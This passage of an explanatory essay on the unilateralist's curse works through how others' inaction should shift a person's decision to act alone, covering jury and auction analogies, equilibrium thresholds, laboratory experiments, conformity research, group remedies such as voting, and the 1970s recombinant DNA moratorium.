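| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 100% | 0.005% |

If each of the others had a 10% chance of considering the question, there is a 35% chance that none of them did, so the researcher should remain mildly in favour. At 50%, she should be strongly against.

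The number of people who could have acted matters much less than the number who seriously considered it. If one person certainly considered publishing and declined, that cancels out the researcher's own analysis. If thousands of people might have considered it but each probably did not, the fact that none of them published cancels out her analysis once the expected number who considered it reaches about two.

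People also keep quiet for reasons unrelated to the merits. They may fear for their jobs, lack time to write the paper or assume somebody else will do it. If half of those who favoured publishing held back for such reasons, the chance that publishing is good would be 9% even if all ten had considered it, the same as if only half had considered it.

It also matters how accurate and independent the others' judgment is. A refusal by someone who is right 90% of the time divides the odds by nine, turning 3 to 1 in favour into 3 to 1 against. But if the ten all relied on the same expert, who is right 75% of the time, their refusals together count as one refusal and reduce the odds from 3 to 1 in favour to even.

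### How long the silence has lasted

The longer an opportunity has been open, the more likely it is that someone has considered it and turned it down. *Biased Social Learning* (Herrera and Hörner, 2012) models this with people who come across an investment at random times, each with some private evidence about whether it is good. Later arrivals can see earlier investments but not earlier refusals, so they cannot tell whether others declined or nobody has had the chance. As time passes without an investment, everyone becomes more pessimistic.

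This pessimism can have a limit. In one of their worked examples, the chance that the investment is good starts at 50%, falls to about 30% by the time five people would on average have come across it, and then levels off at 27%. Near that point, even the most favourable evidence anyone could have would barely justify investing. Almost everyone then declines regardless of their evidence, so you learn almost nothing from further inaction.

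The researcher's odds of 1 to 20,000 depend on each of the ten people having decided without regard to the others. If the last few held back mainly because nobody before them had published, they added little evidence of their own, and she should not count them as separate refusals.

Reading too much into other people's inaction can also lead people to abandon good ideas. In the same example, there is a 14% chance that nobody ever makes a good investment, even though an unlimited number of people come across it. Herrera and Hörner ask how many scientists and entrepreneurs have dropped a new idea because they reasonably believed they were unlikely to be the first to have it. In this example and others like it, people make better decisions on average when they can see refusals as well as investments. Someone who decides against a risky step can therefore help the next person by letting them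 know.

People often do not know how many others have faced the same choice. In *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck study groups whose members choose one after another without knowing their place in the order. Each member has a private signal that is right 70% of the time and sees how many people have acted, but not how many have declined. Someone in a group of ten who has a good signal and sees no action might be first, in which case the inaction is no evidence, or last, in which case nine people have declined. Averaged over all possible places, the odds are 1.03 to 1 in favour of acting, but people in this position in the laboratory acted only 46% of the time.

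The participants in that experiment earned money for their own choices, so what later people did made no difference to them. In a unilateralist situation, later choices matter, because a researcher who holds back changes little if someone else will publish next month anyway. She therefore has to think about the people who have yet to decide as well as those who have already declined.

### The decisive case

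A person's choice changes the outcome only if nobody else acts, because otherwise the act happens anyway. Someone deciding whether to act should therefore ask what the act would be worth if everyone else chose not to do it.

Careful bidders follow the same reasoning at auctions. A bid matters only if it wins, and it wins only if every other company has bid less. A rational company therefore estimates the tract's value on the assumption that it has won, and bids that lower amount. Economists call this bid shading, and Bostrom and colleagues recommend the equivalent for unilateralist situations.

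This reasoning works even if the researcher has heard nothing from anyone. Suppose that only three people can publish, that each is right 75% of the time, and that the other two will publish if their own analyses favour it. Her choice matters only if both of their analyses are unfavourable. If hers is favourable, the chance that publishing is good is then 25%, so she should hold back. With 15 people, the same calculation gives a chance of about 1 in 1.6 million.

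Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that requiring a unanimous verdict can fail to protect innocent defendants, even though any one juror can prevent a conviction. A juror's vote settles the verdict only if all the others vote to convict, so a juror who privately has doubts may conclude that the others must have good reasons and vote to convict as well.

The effect can be large. Suppose 12 jurors cannot confer, each one's impression is right 75% of the time, and all think convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting a guilty one. If each voted on their own impression, they would almost never convict an innocent defendant, but they would acquit 97% of guilty ones. If they all reasoned from the decisive case, they would acquit 43% of guilty defendants and convict 17% of innocent ones.

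### Why simply holding back is not the answer

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* applies Feddersen and Pesendorfer's analysis to the scientists with the dangerous virus. It looks for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. It cannot be an equilibrium for all the scientists to publish whenever their own analysis favours it, because each would then do better to keep quiet, as the researcher did in the group of three.

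But suppose they all follow this reasoning and keep quiet whatever their analyses show. Their silence is then no evidence of what they found. Universal silence is therefore not an equilibrium either, because a scientist with a favourable analysis is back to odds of 3 to 1 and should publish.

The post finds one between these extremes, in which people with a favourable analysis publish only some of the time. They do so just often enough that the others' silence cancels one favourable analysis. For 15 actors who are right 75% of the time and regard both kinds of mistake as equally bad, the chance r of publishing on a favourable analysis must satisfy:

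3 × [(1 − 0.75r) / (1 − 0.25r)]^14 = 1

The solution is about 15%. The formula is the earlier one for silence, with r in place of c, because a person's inaction is equally weak evidence whether they rarely act on a favourable view or rarely consider the question.

If all 15 follow this strategy, someone publishes a harmful paper 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they all take their own analyses at face value. But a good paper goes unpublished 18% of the time, which would almost never happen otherwise. If good and harmful papers are equally common, the group makes a mistake 30% of the time, compared with 49% if they all take their own analyses at face value and 25% if any one of them decided alone. A majority vote of the 15 would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

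Adding more people hardly changes these results. As the group grows, the chance of publishing a harmful paper settles at 42% and the chance of missing a good one at 19%. The results do change with how much worse one mistake is than the other. If each actor wants to be at least 70% sure before publishing, a group of 15 publishes 12% of harmful papers but misses 67% of good ones.

The balance can also favour acting. Suppose three people are each right 60% of the time, and missing a good act would be nine times as bad as doing a harmful one. Acting then makes sense whenever the chance that the act is good is above 10%. If one person judges the act good and the other two judge it harmful, there is still a 40% chance that it is good, so each of them should act on their own judgment.

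Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved more generally that if people have the same goals, the same kind of evidence and no way to communicate, the best strategy they can all share is also an equilibrium. Nobody can improve the group's expected result by departing from it alone.

Armstrong also found that one person can abandon the random part of such a strategy without making the average outcome worse. In the group of 15, if one person always publishes on a favourable analysis while the other 14 do so 15% of the time, the chance of publishing a harmful paper rises from 43% to 55%, but the chance of missing a good one falls from 18% to 5%. These changes cancel out. The strategy is therefore fragile, because each person can reason that their own restraint makes no difference on average. If all 15 act on that reasoning, a harmful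 paper is almost certain to be published.

Armstrong suggests people could probably do even better by taking different roles. If the 15 agreed in advance that only one of them would decide, they would err 25% of the time instead of 30%.

Deciding at random whether to publish a dangerous paper is needed only because the model has just two kinds of evidence, favourable and unfavourable. Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, allow for evidence of any strength and find that the randomness disappears. Each person acts only on evidence stronger than their own cut-off. Publishing 15% of the time on a favourable analysis then means publishing only when the analysis is among the most favourable 15%.

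Whether people decide at the same time or in turn also matters less than one might expect. Dekel and Piccione show in *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections* that when a vote requires unanimity, the equilibria are essentially the same whether people vote simultaneously or in sequence. Someone who has already assumed that nobody else will act learns nothing useful from seeing that nobody has.

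### Raising the threshold

Bostrom and colleagues work out the best cut-off for their own model of numerical estimates. They keep the same errors as before and assume that the true values of possible acts also follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Everybody acts only if their estimate exceeds a threshold T. As Bostrom and colleagues set out in the 2013 working paper, the best threshold for N actors is the value of T that maximises the group's expected gain:

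∫ V × P(V) × [1 − F(T − V)^N] dV

P(V) is the probability that an act has value V, and the expression in square brackets is the probability that at least one of the N actors has an estimate above T.

The best threshold is zero for a lone actor, 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. The same calculation gives about 1.5 for ten and 1.8 for twenty.

The threshold rises so quickly because an actor's choice is decisive only when none of the others acts. Suppose one of four actors estimates an act's value at +0.5. On its own, that estimate implies an expected value of +0.25, because half of an unusually high estimate is likely to be error. But if the other three would act on any estimate above zero and none of them does, the expected value falls to about −0.5.

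The table shows how often an act goes ahead when any of four people can do it. In the first column they all act on any estimate above zero, in the second they all use a threshold of 1, and in the third only one of them uses that threshold.

| True value | All use 0 | All use 1 | One uses 1, three use 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 9% | 0.5% | 7% |
| −1 | 50% | 9% | 42% |
| −0.5 | 77% | 24% | 69% |
| +0.5 | 99% | 77% | 98% |
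| +1 | 99.9% | 94% | 99.8% |
| +2 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The higher threshold blocks most harmful acts and almost no very good ones, but it also blocks some moderately good ones. An act worth +0.5 fails to happen 23% of the time, compared with 1% when everyone acts on any favourable estimate.

This drawback is usually worth accepting. Over all the acts in the model, four people who take their estimates at face value achieve about 58% of the gain they would achieve if they knew every act's true value. A lone actor achieves 71%, and four people with a threshold of 1 achieve 82%. The four with a threshold do better than a lone actor, unlike the 15 scientists, because they can tell strong evidence from weak and act only on the strong.

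Very little of this benefit remains if only one person raises their threshold. The chance of an act worth −1 going ahead falls only from 50% to 42%, because any of the other three can still do it. Someone in this position should be even more cautious, with a threshold of about 2.5, because restraint from three people who would act on any favourable estimate is much stronger evidence against the act than restraint from three cautious people. If the others would never act whatever they thought, their restraint is no evidence and the right threshold is zero.

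### Estimating how many others there are

Anyone using this method has to know or estimate the number of actors, as Bostrom and colleagues note, but does not need to know who they are. A rough figure is enough in a large group, because going from ten actors to twenty raises the best threshold only from about 1.5 to 1.8. The difference between one actor and four matters much more.

A person can start by asking how they came to have the opportunity. If a discovery followed from a standard method that many laboratories use, others have probably made it. If it depended on an accident or an unusual combination of skills, nobody else may have. Other physicists were doing experiments similar to Rotblat's, and Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that some had also decided to keep quiet.

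It also helps to ask how long the opportunity has existed and whether those who noticed it had any reason to look into it. If a thousand people have read a paper that contains a dangerous hint, but only five know enough to recognise it, the number whose inaction counts as evidence is probably close to five.

Some of the most informative people may no longer be able to act. A laboratory that judged a line of research too dangerous may have stopped developing the skills and equipment for it years ago. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if only those able to carry out a risky act vote on it, the vote may be skewed toward people who favoured it. A count of refusals may be skewed in the same way if it leaves out laboratories that dropped the research.

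Other people's past decisions not to act can become weaker evidence when circumstances change. The outbreak of war changed Rotblat's mind about keeping quiet. Physicists who had kept quiet in the spring had made that choice before the war, so their silence was weak evidence about what to do in the autumn.

If you have already lowered your estimate of an action's value because others declined to take it, also raising your threshold for acting because of those people would count their refusals twice. You should then raise the threshold only to account for people who have yet to decide.

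### What the method asks of people

The thresholds assume that everyone knows how the values of possible acts are distributed and how large people's errors are, and also knows that these errors are independent and that everyone else is using the same strategy. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that this way of lifting the curse may usually be infeasible, because people only roughly approximate ideal reasoners and the value of a real act can seldom be expressed as a single number.

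*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* is more hopeful. It argues that people can see that acting on their own signal alone is a mistake even if their starting beliefs differ. It cites studies of juries and oil auctions in which people or firms seemed to allow for the case in which their own choice decided the outcome.

Without doing any mathematics, a person can imagine learning that everyone else who looked carefully at the act had decided against it, and ask whether it would still seem right. It may if the person has evidence that the others lack. If a test had made the researcher 95% sure that publishing was good, two refusals by people who are right 75% of the time would still leave a 68% chance that it was. A third refusal would reduce the chance to 41%.

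This exception is easy to abuse, because people who have overestimated an act's value usually think the others have missed something. The claim is more convincing if the person can name the missing fact and explain why the others could not have known it. A general feeling of seeing further than one's colleagues is less convincing, because someone making an unusually large error would feel the same way.

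People can also overcorrect. Suppose four careful people each believe the other three will act on any favourable estimate. Each therefore acts only if their own estimate is above 2.5, which would be the right threshold if that belief were true. An act worth +1 would then go ahead only 24% of the time, compared with 94% if they all knew the others were being careful and used a threshold of 1.

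## Do people act alone too often?

People could act alone too often or too seldom. As *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues, the curse is much weaker among people who reason from the case where their own choice is decisive, so its practical importance depends on whether people actually reason that way.

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments on this question with 1,518 participants, and three supplementary studies with another 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios in which one person could force an outcome on everyone, and laypeople played economic games. The people able to act always shared a goal but had different information, as in Bostrom and colleagues' model. They usually acted alone too often, though not always. Lewis (2025) still listed the study as a working paper in a March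 2025 CV.

### The two-box game

Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of the fifth experiment, describes one of the games. A prize is equally likely to be in Box A or Box B. The group opens Box A unless at least one member insists on Box B. Each member gets a private hint pointing to one of the boxes and is told the chance, from 51% to 100%, that the hint is correct. Members decide in advance how reliable a hint for Box B would have to be before they would insist on that box.

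Someone playing alone should follow any hint, since even a 51% hint makes one box the better bet. In a group, a member should reason from the decisive case, in which the others' restraint suggests that their hints were weak or pointed to Box A. Suppose all N members use the same threshold t, written as a fraction. If the prize is in Box B, each member insists with probability 1 − t², and if it is in Box A, with probability (1 − t)². At the best threshold, a hint that is only just strong enough exactly balances the evidence from the other members' restraint:

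t / (1 − t) = [(2 − t) / t]^(N − 1)

The left side is the odds in favour of Box B given a member's own hint. The right side is how strongly the restraint of the other N − 1 members points to Box A. The solution is 50% for one member, 67% for two and 82% for five.

Participants' thresholds barely changed with group size. Baldava approximates the experimental average as about 76% in groups of three, plus 0.025 percentage points for each extra member. The table compares these averages with the best thresholds for a one-cent prize, assuming for simplicity that everyone in a group uses the same threshold.

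| Group size | Participants' average threshold | Best threshold | Chance of winning with the average threshold | Chance of winning with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 82% |
| 10 | 76% | 89% | 77% | 89% |
| 40 | 77% | 96% | 55% | 95% |
| 100 | 78% | 98% | 50% | 97% |

Groups of three do about as well as they can. Larger groups should win more often because they have more information, but the curse makes them win less often. With 40 members, the group wrongly opens Box B 89% of the time when the prize is in Box A, compared with 6% at the best threshold. A group of 100 opens Box B almost regardless of where the prize is, so it wins half the time. A single player who followed every hint would win 75% of the time.

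Real groups would probably do somewhat worse than the table suggests, because some people are less cautious than others and they are the most likely to insist on opening the box. In Baldava's simulation, individual thresholds have a standard deviation of 13.5 percentage points, which raises the chance that a group of ten wrongly opens Box B from 45% to a little over half.

### Slight advantages and sole blame

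Lewis and colleagues explain these results by two opposing tendencies. People often act when, based on their own information, they expect the outcome to be only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. This would be sensible if no one else could act. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) describes a more general form of the mistake, in which people correctly predict how often others will act but underestimate how much those choices depend on what the others know.

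The other tendency is what Lewis and colleagues call responsibility aversion, the avoidance of sole responsibility for an unexpectedly bad outcome. It leads people to decline some acts that look desirable. A player who insists on Box B and is wrong is solely responsible for losing the group's prize, whereas everyone shares responsibility if the group keeps Box A and loses.

Raising the prize from one cent to one dollar increased the average threshold by about 4.4 percentage points, by Baldava's approximation. The larger prize should not have changed the best threshold, because it raises the cost of wrongly opening either box equally. Fear of causing a larger loss is a more natural explanation.

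The extra caution helps most when few people can act, because a small group needs little of it. On Baldava's figures, people playing for a dollar in a group of three have an average threshold of about 80%, above the ideal 74%, so they would fail to open Box B 27% of the time when the prize is there, instead of 17%. In a group of ten, the same increase in caution closes only about a third of the gap between the average threshold and the ideal one, and in a group of 40 less than a quarter.

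This fits the pattern that Lewis and colleagues report. People usually act when they see a slight advantage in doing so, and so succumb to the curse, but fear of blame reduces this excess action when only a few people can act and they know the stakes are high.

People who fear sole blame have some reason to. *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations* (Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues, 2022) asked 1,002 participants how much to punish people whose actions had led to someone's death. Participants assigned less punishment to people who had acted in a group than to people who had acted alone, even when the deaths were accidental. The difference disappeared when the attempt failed and nobody died. The paper attributes the difference to a belief that each group member had done less to cause the harm. A scientist who publishes a dangerous result alone can therefore expect harsher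 treatment than members of a committee that makes the same mistake.

Fear of blame is a poor substitute for allowing for the curse, though, because it depends on different things. Someone who can post a document anonymously has little to fear, even if many others could have posted it and chose not to. The curse gives the only person who can prevent a disaster no reason to hold back, but that person may still have a lot to fear. In the two-box game, a lone player who demanded an 80% hint before choosing Box B would lower their chance of winning from 75% to 66%.

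These experiments cannot show which of the two tendencies is stronger outside the laboratory. The professionals were responding to scenarios, and a dollar is a small loss. People facing a real decision may worry about their careers or prosecution, which would strengthen responsibility aversion. They may also have spent years on a project or have a reputation to gain from it, which would make a slight apparent advantage more tempting.

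### The historical record

Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether universal adoption of the principle of conformity would have done more good than harm in the past. Much of what people now regard as progress began with "mavericks, dissidents, and visionaries" whose contemporaries would have been hostile to what they were doing. Their main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

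Critics of the principle often cite other cases, but these vary in how well they fit the theory. Oskar Schindler, a German industrialist, saved about 1,200 Jews during the Holocaust. Harriet Tubman escaped from slavery in Maryland and returned about 13 times to guide some 70 people to freedom. Both defied authorities whose goals were monstrous, so they were not honestly disagreeing about how to serve a shared goal. Many others who could have helped did not, often because they feared for their lives, so their inaction was little evidence that rescue was a bad idea.

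Stanislav Petrov was the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. He reported it as a false alarm and turned out to be right. Petrov blocked an action instead of starting one, so the relevant danger would have been spoiling. But judging the warning was his job, and he was not one of many officers who could each have dismissed it. He also had a specific reason for doubt, since he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles.

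The case of Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor in Vienna, is a better test. In 1847 he made doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution before examining women in childbirth. The death rate in his clinic fell from about 18% in April to about 2% in June, yet many leading doctors rejected his explanation. They presumably wanted their patients to live as much as he did but disagreed with him about the facts. More women would have died if a rule had made him wait for their agreement. However, the washing was cheap, and Semmelweis could stop it at any time and see within weeks whether it worked, none of which was true of Thomas Austin's release of rabbits.

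These cases are good arguments against a general duty to conform. They say less about how often well-meaning people misjudge an irreversible act.

### Why the famous cases may mislead

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that acting alone may only seem to succeed often, because people may remember the successes better than the failures. If histories were ten times as likely to record a success as a failure, we would expect ten recorded successes for every recorded failure even if the two were equally common.

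This is plausible but does not establish that acting alone usually does harm. Some failures are also memorable, including Austin's, and the historical record also omits discoveries that people were too timid to announce. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that successes may stand out because they were more extreme, though less frequent, than failures. If so, acting alone could still be worthwhile on balance, since one success worth 20 outweighs nine failures that each do a harm of 1. Using history to judge the principle therefore requires estimating the size of the gains and losses as well as counting them.

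They add that the principle may not rule out all the admired cases if the group whose views count is broader than the people able to act. For example, many outsiders might have voted for Ellsberg to release the documents. Counting outsiders' views is reasonable when an act affects the public, but it makes the principle harder to test. If its defenders can choose the group after learning how things turned out, they can reconcile the principle with almost any success.

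Their most important reply is that the curse could be real even if it has benefited humanity. If scholars in past ages were far too deferential to authority, then failing to allow for the curse may have brought the amount of independent action closer to the right level. Suppose ten people can each act, and tradition leads each of them to do so only if they estimate the act's value to be at least 2.5, when the best threshold in the earlier model is about 1.5. An act worth +1 then goes ahead only half the time, compared with 97% at the best threshold, so persuading these people to be more cautious would make things worse.

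*Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, a blog post about the 2016 paper, raises the possibility that people already conform, without thinking about it, roughly as much as is needed to counter the curse. If so, consciously following the principle would make them conform too much. The post contrasts the principle with the work of the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who blames conformity for many irrational group decisions.

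Bostrom and colleagues suggest, without measuring it, that the curse may be a greater danger in science now than ever before. Before the Enlightenment, they say, there was plausibly a strong bias against departing from the views of the Church. That bias may now be weak or absent, because scientists win prizes for being original and for being first.

### How strong is the pressure to conform?

Psychologists have measured conformity more directly. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked American college students to say which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. People working alone got it wrong less than 1% of the time. But each student answered after several others who were secretly working with Asch and who sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. When they did, the students gave the wrong answer about 37% of the time, though roughly a quarter of the students never did. When just one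 other person gave the right answer, students conformed about a quarter as often.

Later studies disagree about how much this result depends on time and place. Perrin and Spencer (1980) repeated the experiment with British students of science and engineering and found only one conforming answer in 396 trials. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 studies from 17 countries and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. But *The Power of Social Influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) repeated the experiment with 210 participants and found an error rate of 33%, close to Asch's. The rate fell to 25% when participants were paid for correct answers. The conformity rate for political opinions was 38%.

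The pressure is real, but at this size it would do little to counter the curse. If a third of those who favoured the earlier harmful act worth −1 backed down because of the others, the chance that at least one of ten people would go ahead would fall only from 82% to 67%.

Much stronger pressure would reduce the danger but also prevent many good acts. If nine in ten people backed down, the harmful act would happen 15% of the time, but an act worth +1 would happen only 58% of the time. With the best threshold of 1.5, the harmful act would happen 6% of the time and the good one 97%. Unlike a threshold, social pressure may deter people with strong evidence as well as those with weak evidence.

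Asch's experiment is also an imperfect guide to these decisions. His participants had to contradict other people to their faces, about something they could see for themselves. A researcher deciding whether to publish may not know what anyone else thinks, and the evidence is usually ambiguous. She might defer more readily because she is less sure, or feel less pressure because nobody has objected yet.

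### Finding out which bias is stronger

An anonymous survey could help to separate the two biases in a given field. Researchers could ask everyone able to take a certain kind of action what they privately thought of it, then watch what happened. If people often went ahead when most of the group privately opposed the action, the curse would be the more likely problem. If most people privately favoured an action and nobody took it, fear or deference would be more likely. The survey would have to ask about values as well as expected consequences.

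Better evidence would be the outcomes of close calls, where people only just decided to act or only just held back. If the steps they narrowly decided to take usually turned out badly, their thresholds for acting are too low. The thresholds are too high if the steps they held back from usually turned out well once someone finally took them. The average outcome of acting alone would be misleading, because it could be good if most such acts are plainly beneficial, even if people also take many doubtful steps that they should not.

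Another useful question is whether people grow more cautious as more of them become able to act. In the two-box game, they hardly did. If ten laboratories are no more careful than two would be with the same kind of discovery, their field probably has a problem with the curse, unless something else, such as a regulator, restrains them.

It is hard to tell whether people act alone too often because they rarely record their decisions not to act. Journals and review boards that screen risky research are better placed than most to find out, because they could keep a confidential list of what they turned down and check years later whether someone else published it and what resulted.

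Until such evidence exists, a field's incentives offer a rough guide. The curse is likely to be stronger where many people could act, the first to act gets the credit, and any harm would be spread thinly or hard to trace, as is often the case for a biologist with a striking result. Conformity is likely to be stronger where few people could act and the law or an employer would punish them for it, as with officials who handle classified documents. AI researchers can be in either position, since publishing a new method may build their reputation and disclosing an employer's secrets may end their career.

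## Consulting, voting and deferring to a group

Someone who sets a threshold alone has to guess how many others could act and how careful they are. People who can communicate with each other have better options. Bostrom and colleagues (2016) compare several remedies for a group of five, using the same model as before. The last column of the table gives the average gain under each rule as a share of what the group would gain if it knew every act's true value.

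| Rule for five actors | An act worth −1 goes ahead | An act worth +1 goes ahead | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own estimate | 58% | over 99.9% | 53% |
| One person decides for all | 16% | 84% | 71% |
| Each uses the best threshold (about 1.13) | 8% | 95% | 83% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% | 88% |
| All pool their estimates | 1% | 99% | 91% |

Sandberg, one of the paper's three authors, ranked the methods in the same order on a mailing list in 2012. He estimated that each step up to the majority vote roughly halves the group's losses, and that pooling adds only a little more. The improvements in the model are smaller.

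### Sharing evidence and reasons

People who pool their evidence can all work from the same average estimate, so nobody is left with an unusually optimistic one. In theory, talking should lead rational people to agree. Robert Aumann proved that they cannot disagree if they start from the same assumptions and their conclusions are common knowledge, meaning everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on.

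Real people start from different assumptions, and Bostrom and colleagues note that disagreements often persist after everyone has heard the obvious facts. Sharing evidence also takes time, and the actors may not know who the others are. Sometimes the evidence is itself dangerous to share, as with the airborne virus.

Pooling also does little to correct errors that people share. If the five actors' errors had a correlation of 0.6, pooling would achieve 77% of the possible gain, compared with 71% for one person alone.

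### Voting

A majority vote follows the group's median estimate, so one wild guess cannot decide the outcome. Each person only has to vote yes or no, yet the method does almost as well as pooling all of the group's information.

In the model, people also have no reason to vote against their own judgment. In a majority vote among five, one vote is decisive only if the other four split evenly, and then their views cancel out. This depends on the voting rule. Honest voting is often not an equilibrium, as *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (2024) notes, and the jurors who needed a unanimous verdict were one example.

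A vote helps only if people accept the result. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) models how groups reach binding agreements, and notes that an agreement between sovereign parties takes effect only once every party has signed, but usually lets any one of them leave. If one of the five ignores the vote and goes ahead whenever their own estimate is favourable, the chance of the harmful act rises from 3% to 17%.

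### Deferring to laws and institutions

Laws, regulators or professional customs often already keep individuals from making the decision alone. In the early 2000s, some people thought two published studies could help someone make biological weapons. A group of scientific journals then agreed to screen papers for such material and seek outside advice on risky ones. The agreement had no legal force, but Bostrom and colleagues think it may have helped to lift the curse.

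The five-actor comparison leaves out institutions because their accuracy depends on how they decide. An official whose judgment is no better than the actors' would do as well as a single decider, and a good committee might match the majority vote. The great advantage of institutions is that people already accept them.

But they can be biased, and their authority usually doesn't extend beyond one country. If twenty countries each let a majority vote of five independent experts decide whether to allow an act worth −1, each country wrongly allows it only 3% of the time, but the chance that at least one does is 47%.

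### Letting one person decide

Bostrom and colleagues also consider a deliberately silly rule, under which the tallest person able to act goes ahead if they think the act worthwhile, and everyone else holds back. This removes the curse because having more people able to act no longer makes the act more likely. The rule needs almost no communication, provided that everyone can tell who is tallest.

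The group then has no protection against that person's mistakes, and Bostrom and colleagues think such a rule is very unlikely to be widely accepted. Choosing the decider for good judgment would help a great deal. In the model, a single decider whose errors were half as large as the others' would achieve 89% of the possible gain, slightly more than a majority vote of all five.

### Imagining the vote

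People who cannot communicate can each predict how a vote would go and act only if they expect a majority in favour. If everyone predicted the others' views perfectly, this would work as well as a real vote.

People tend to expect others to agree with them, and in the model they are right to. Someone who knows only their own estimate of +1 should think there is a 66% chance that any given colleague also favours the act. Anyone with a favourable estimate would therefore predict a majority in favour and go ahead, and the curse would be as strong as before.

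Bostrom and colleagues expect the rule to help somewhat even when predictions are poor, as long as the optimists realise they are optimists. To realise this, the optimists need outside information, such as colleagues' published views, a survey of the field, or the knowledge that others had the chance to act and declined.

### Complying in action, defying in thought

People who pool evidence or treat others' refusals as evidence defer by changing their belief about the act, while people who accept the result of a vote change only what they do. Bostrom and colleagues sum up the second approach as "comply in action, defy in thought".

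A researcher who loses a vote on publishing can still think publishing is right. She can argue for it and ask for another vote when new evidence appears, but she does not publish. Her continued disagreement is useful to the group because if everyone adopted the majority's opinion after each vote, the next vote would reflect little independent judgment.

Her colleagues' votes are evidence about whether to publish, just as their inaction would be, so she can reasonably follow the slogan and defy them in thought only if she has evidence they lack or doubts their judgment. The rule is most useful for people who should change their minds but cannot, because it prevents the harm without anyone having to persuade them first.

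Deferring to a group also requires people to do what they sincerely believe is worse. A rule consequentialist, who judges acts by whether they follow the rules that would work best if generally accepted, can regard such deference as a moral duty. Others can treat it as a practical guide, on the grounds that people who defer will serve the common good more often than people who trust their own judgment.

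### Who should vote

Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should have a vote. Those able to act are often the easiest group to identify, but a vote among them leaves out anyone who has already given up the work as too dangerous. Suppose ten laboratories assess an act whose true value is −1, and the five most doubtful drop the research. The act then needs only three votes from the remaining five, and it gets them whenever at least three of the original ten favour it, which happens 20% of the time. If all ten voted, a majority would favour it about 0.2% of the time.

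Including every competent judge corrects this, but somebody has to decide who is competent. Extra experts also add little if they make the same errors as the others.

The case for including everyone affected is moral as well as practical. In an example from the 2016 paper, two of the three people able to act are in favour, while almost all of the millions who would live with the consequences are opposed. It seems wrong to count only three votes. But most of those millions may know little about the technical risks, and some have far more at stake than others. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), a paper on who may authorise collective decisions, warns that weighting votes by what people stand to lose would reward exaggeration, and suggests caps and auditable measures of exposure.

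A sensible compromise is to ask competent judges, including those who have abandoned the research, to estimate what would happen, and to ask the people who would bear the risk, or their representatives, whether it is acceptable.

Some voters may not intend to accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations able to cool the planet, one of which wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the outcome. Letting it vote seems unfair to the four that have given up some of their freedom by agreeing to accept the result, and excluding it gives others a reason to make the same commitment. Its estimate is still evidence, so the four can listen to its arguments without counting its vote.

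### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the 1970s molecular biologists used several of these remedies. According to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, told a summer class in 1971 that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared the bacteria might spread cancer and telephoned her supervisor, Paul Berg. Berg at first saw no real danger, but he consulted others and suspended the work that winter.

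By 1973 new methods had made such experiments easy, and one laboratory's restraint was no longer enough. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. *Trust in Science* describes these as adding genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins to DNA that copies itself, and joining such DNA to DNA from animal viruses. Many scientists protested, but Berg and Singer (1995) recalled in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the moratorium "was universally observed". In February 1975 the Asilomar conference replaced it with strict guidelines.

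Nobody enforced the moratorium. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, attributes its success mainly to informal social pressure. The people calling for restraint were leaders of the field, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the key cloning method. The organisers kept the list of experiments short, partly so others would accept it, and a conference was already planned to review it. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects a similar agreement would be harder today because the field was small then and faced less commercial pressure.

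Scientists also had selfish reasons to cooperate. Many wanted to avoid government regulation, and on the last night of the conference a law professor alarmed them by describing their legal liability if anyone was harmed. The National Institutes of Health, which provided most of the funding, later made its guidelines a condition of its grants.

Perfect compliance is hard to verify, since a secret experiment might have left no trace. A later breach became known only through a rumour. In 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned rat insulin genes using a piece of DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. By Yi's account, the team kept working with the clones after learning of the mistake and eventually destroyed them.

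Commercial interests had appeared even earlier. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the cloning method on behalf of Cohen and Boyer. Mertz had worked out an easy way to join DNA but refused to clone with it, and others received the credit and the patents.

The conference was a less impressive example of group decision-making than the moratorium. Its organisers planned not to hold a vote because they expected no consensus. The participants insisted on voting and overwhelmingly approved the recommendations, but the organisers edited the text afterwards. Cohen and Boyer later claimed that the atmosphere had made people afraid to speak or vote honestly. Grace reports the complaint and says it is hard to assess. A secret ballot would have partly addressed it.

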